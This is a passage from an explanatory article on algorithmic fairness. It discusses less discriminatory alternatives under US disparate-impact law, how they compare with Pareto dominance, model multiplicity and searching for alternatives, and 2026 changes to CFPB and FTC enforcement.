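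One of the selected rules for German Credit applied an almost fixed threshold to one group and a much more gradual one to the other. This brought the groups' average utilities closer together by making outcomes for the second group depend more on chance. Members of that group might reasonably object, so the lender has good reason to consult them before using the rule.

Gupta and colleagues set the utilities themselves, using plausible costs and benefits for each field. They acknowledge that people may dispute these values and recommend that those affected help set them. The experiments therefore show what stakeholders could look at, but not whether they would agree on a rule.

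### Less discriminatory alternatives

US discrimination law contains a comparison that resembles a dominance test. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, people can challenge a practice that appears neutral but affects a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, describe the usual test:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice led to a disparity.
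2. The defendant shows that the practice has a business justification.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same business interest.

According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024), a less discriminatory alternative must be at least as effective for the business as the current model and have less disparity. Researchers typically measure effectiveness by accuracy and disparity by selection rates. An alternative that meets both conditions dominates the current model. If the company uses D, B is a less discriminatory alternative. A model with the same disparity as the current one and less error also dominates it, but is not less discriminatory.

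The test effectively sets a minimum accuracy equal to that of the current model. For a company that uses A, the minimum is 0.86, so neither B nor C counts as an alternative. An accurate but very unequal model can therefore pass the test while a fairer but less accurate one fails.

Researchers can make the test stricter by considering each kind of mistake separately. Laufer and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gillis and others that searches among linear classifiers and sets separate limits on the false positive and false negative rates. B would also pass this stricter test against D, since it turns away fewer suitable applicants (82 rather than 88) and invites fewer unsuitable ones (88 rather than 102).

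### Where the law differs from dominance

A model that is even slightly less accurate than another cannot dominate it, but it may still qualify as an alternative under the law. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that some lower courts in employment cases have required an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for employment discrimination, has suggested the looser standard of "comparably effective". If a court considered B comparably effective despite its 30 extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants, B would be an alternative to A.

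Unlike dominance, comparison with a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose the court accepts up to 0.03 more error. B is then an alternative to A, and a model with error 0.20 and disparity 0.05 is an alternative to B. But that model is not an alternative to A, because its error is 0.06 higher. A company that switched twice would end up with a model that the court would not have required at the start.

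If cost were a third objective, a fairer and equally accurate model that cost slightly more than the current one would not dominate it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* notes, however, that courts have found that a less discriminatory practice may involve some administrative cost.

The law may also rule out group-specific thresholds. Basing a credit decision directly on a protected characteristic is disparate treatment, a separate form of discrimination, so a lender that uses them to solve one legal problem could create another.

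The greatest difference is in what counts as proof. Laufer and colleagues show that measured accuracy and disparity can never be enough proof. Suppose a plaintiff has the company's development data, which include the true outcomes, and a list of later applicants, whose outcomes are mostly unknown. The plaintiff could propose a rule that invites exactly the suitable people in the first dataset and everyone in the second. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for hiring.

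A researcher would expose such a rule by testing it on fresh data, but in court there may be none, because the plaintiff has already seen all the available data. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should use a standard of reasonableness to judge how an alternative is likely to perform in future. One factor is whether the alternative is much more complex than the current model, since complex models are more likely to fit chance patterns in a particular dataset.

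### Searching for an alternative

Less discriminatory alternatives are plausible because many models can be equally accurate while making different decisions about individuals and groups, which is called model multiplicity. Laufer and colleagues calculated which combinations of accuracy and disparity are mathematically possible for given group sizes and base rates, and found that a classifier with less disparity exists in most reasonable settings. For the company's groups, Zhao and Gordon's bound requires an error of at least 0.10 at zero disparity, so it does not rule out a model that is as accurate as A and has no disparity. However, the company's recorded features might not be informative enough to produce one.

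Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the best alternative is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They argue that this is unlikely to prevent useful searches in practice, because a company can find a better model without finding the best one. In their tests on real datasets, randomly generating other models of the same type reduced disparity on new data in some cases, sometimes without any loss of utility.

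That result weakens the defence that a search would be too hard, but it doesn't show that every company has an alternative. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that none exists. Wilms and Heitz mention a test that addresses this by using scaling laws, which predict how performance changes with the size of a model and its training data. It requires test data, a small part of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of its training data.

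Who should search for an alternative is another open question. In the three-step test, the plaintiff has to produce the alternative, although the company has the data and the expertise. Some scholars whom Laufer and colleagues cite would require the company to search.

### Current standing in US law

The status of disparate-impact claims depends on the field. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, summarised the Supreme Court's decisions in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026):

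| Field | Supreme Court decision on disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|
| Employment | Allowed under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (*Griggs v. Duke Power*, 1971) |
| Age discrimination in employment | Allowed, according to a plurality of the justices (*Smith v. City of Jackson*, 2005) |
| Housing | Allowed under the Fair Housing Act (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| Credit | None under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |

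In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, which ends nearly 50 years of regulation. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

The CFPB mainly argues that the act prohibits discrimination but, unlike the other statutes, does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. It also feared that lenders would take race or sex into account to avoid liability. Many opponents replied that the act's text and history support disparate-impact claims, and that these claims are especially important as lenders rely more on AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear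 whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing them. It was the second lawsuit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

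The company in the example screens job applicants, so the *Griggs* decision still applies to it, whatever happens to the credit rule. Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act. The change matters most for other loans, such as credit cards and business credit.

Gillis and colleagues also consider whether such cases could be based on laws against unfair business practices, which exist at the federal level and in every state. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. This test is closer to a weighted sum than to dominance. A plaintiff could argue that the harm from A's extra 14 points of disparity outweighs the benefit of 30 fewer mistakes, even though no available model dominates A. But regulators have not settled how to measure the injury or weigh it against the benefits, and some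 state laws exempt most lenders.
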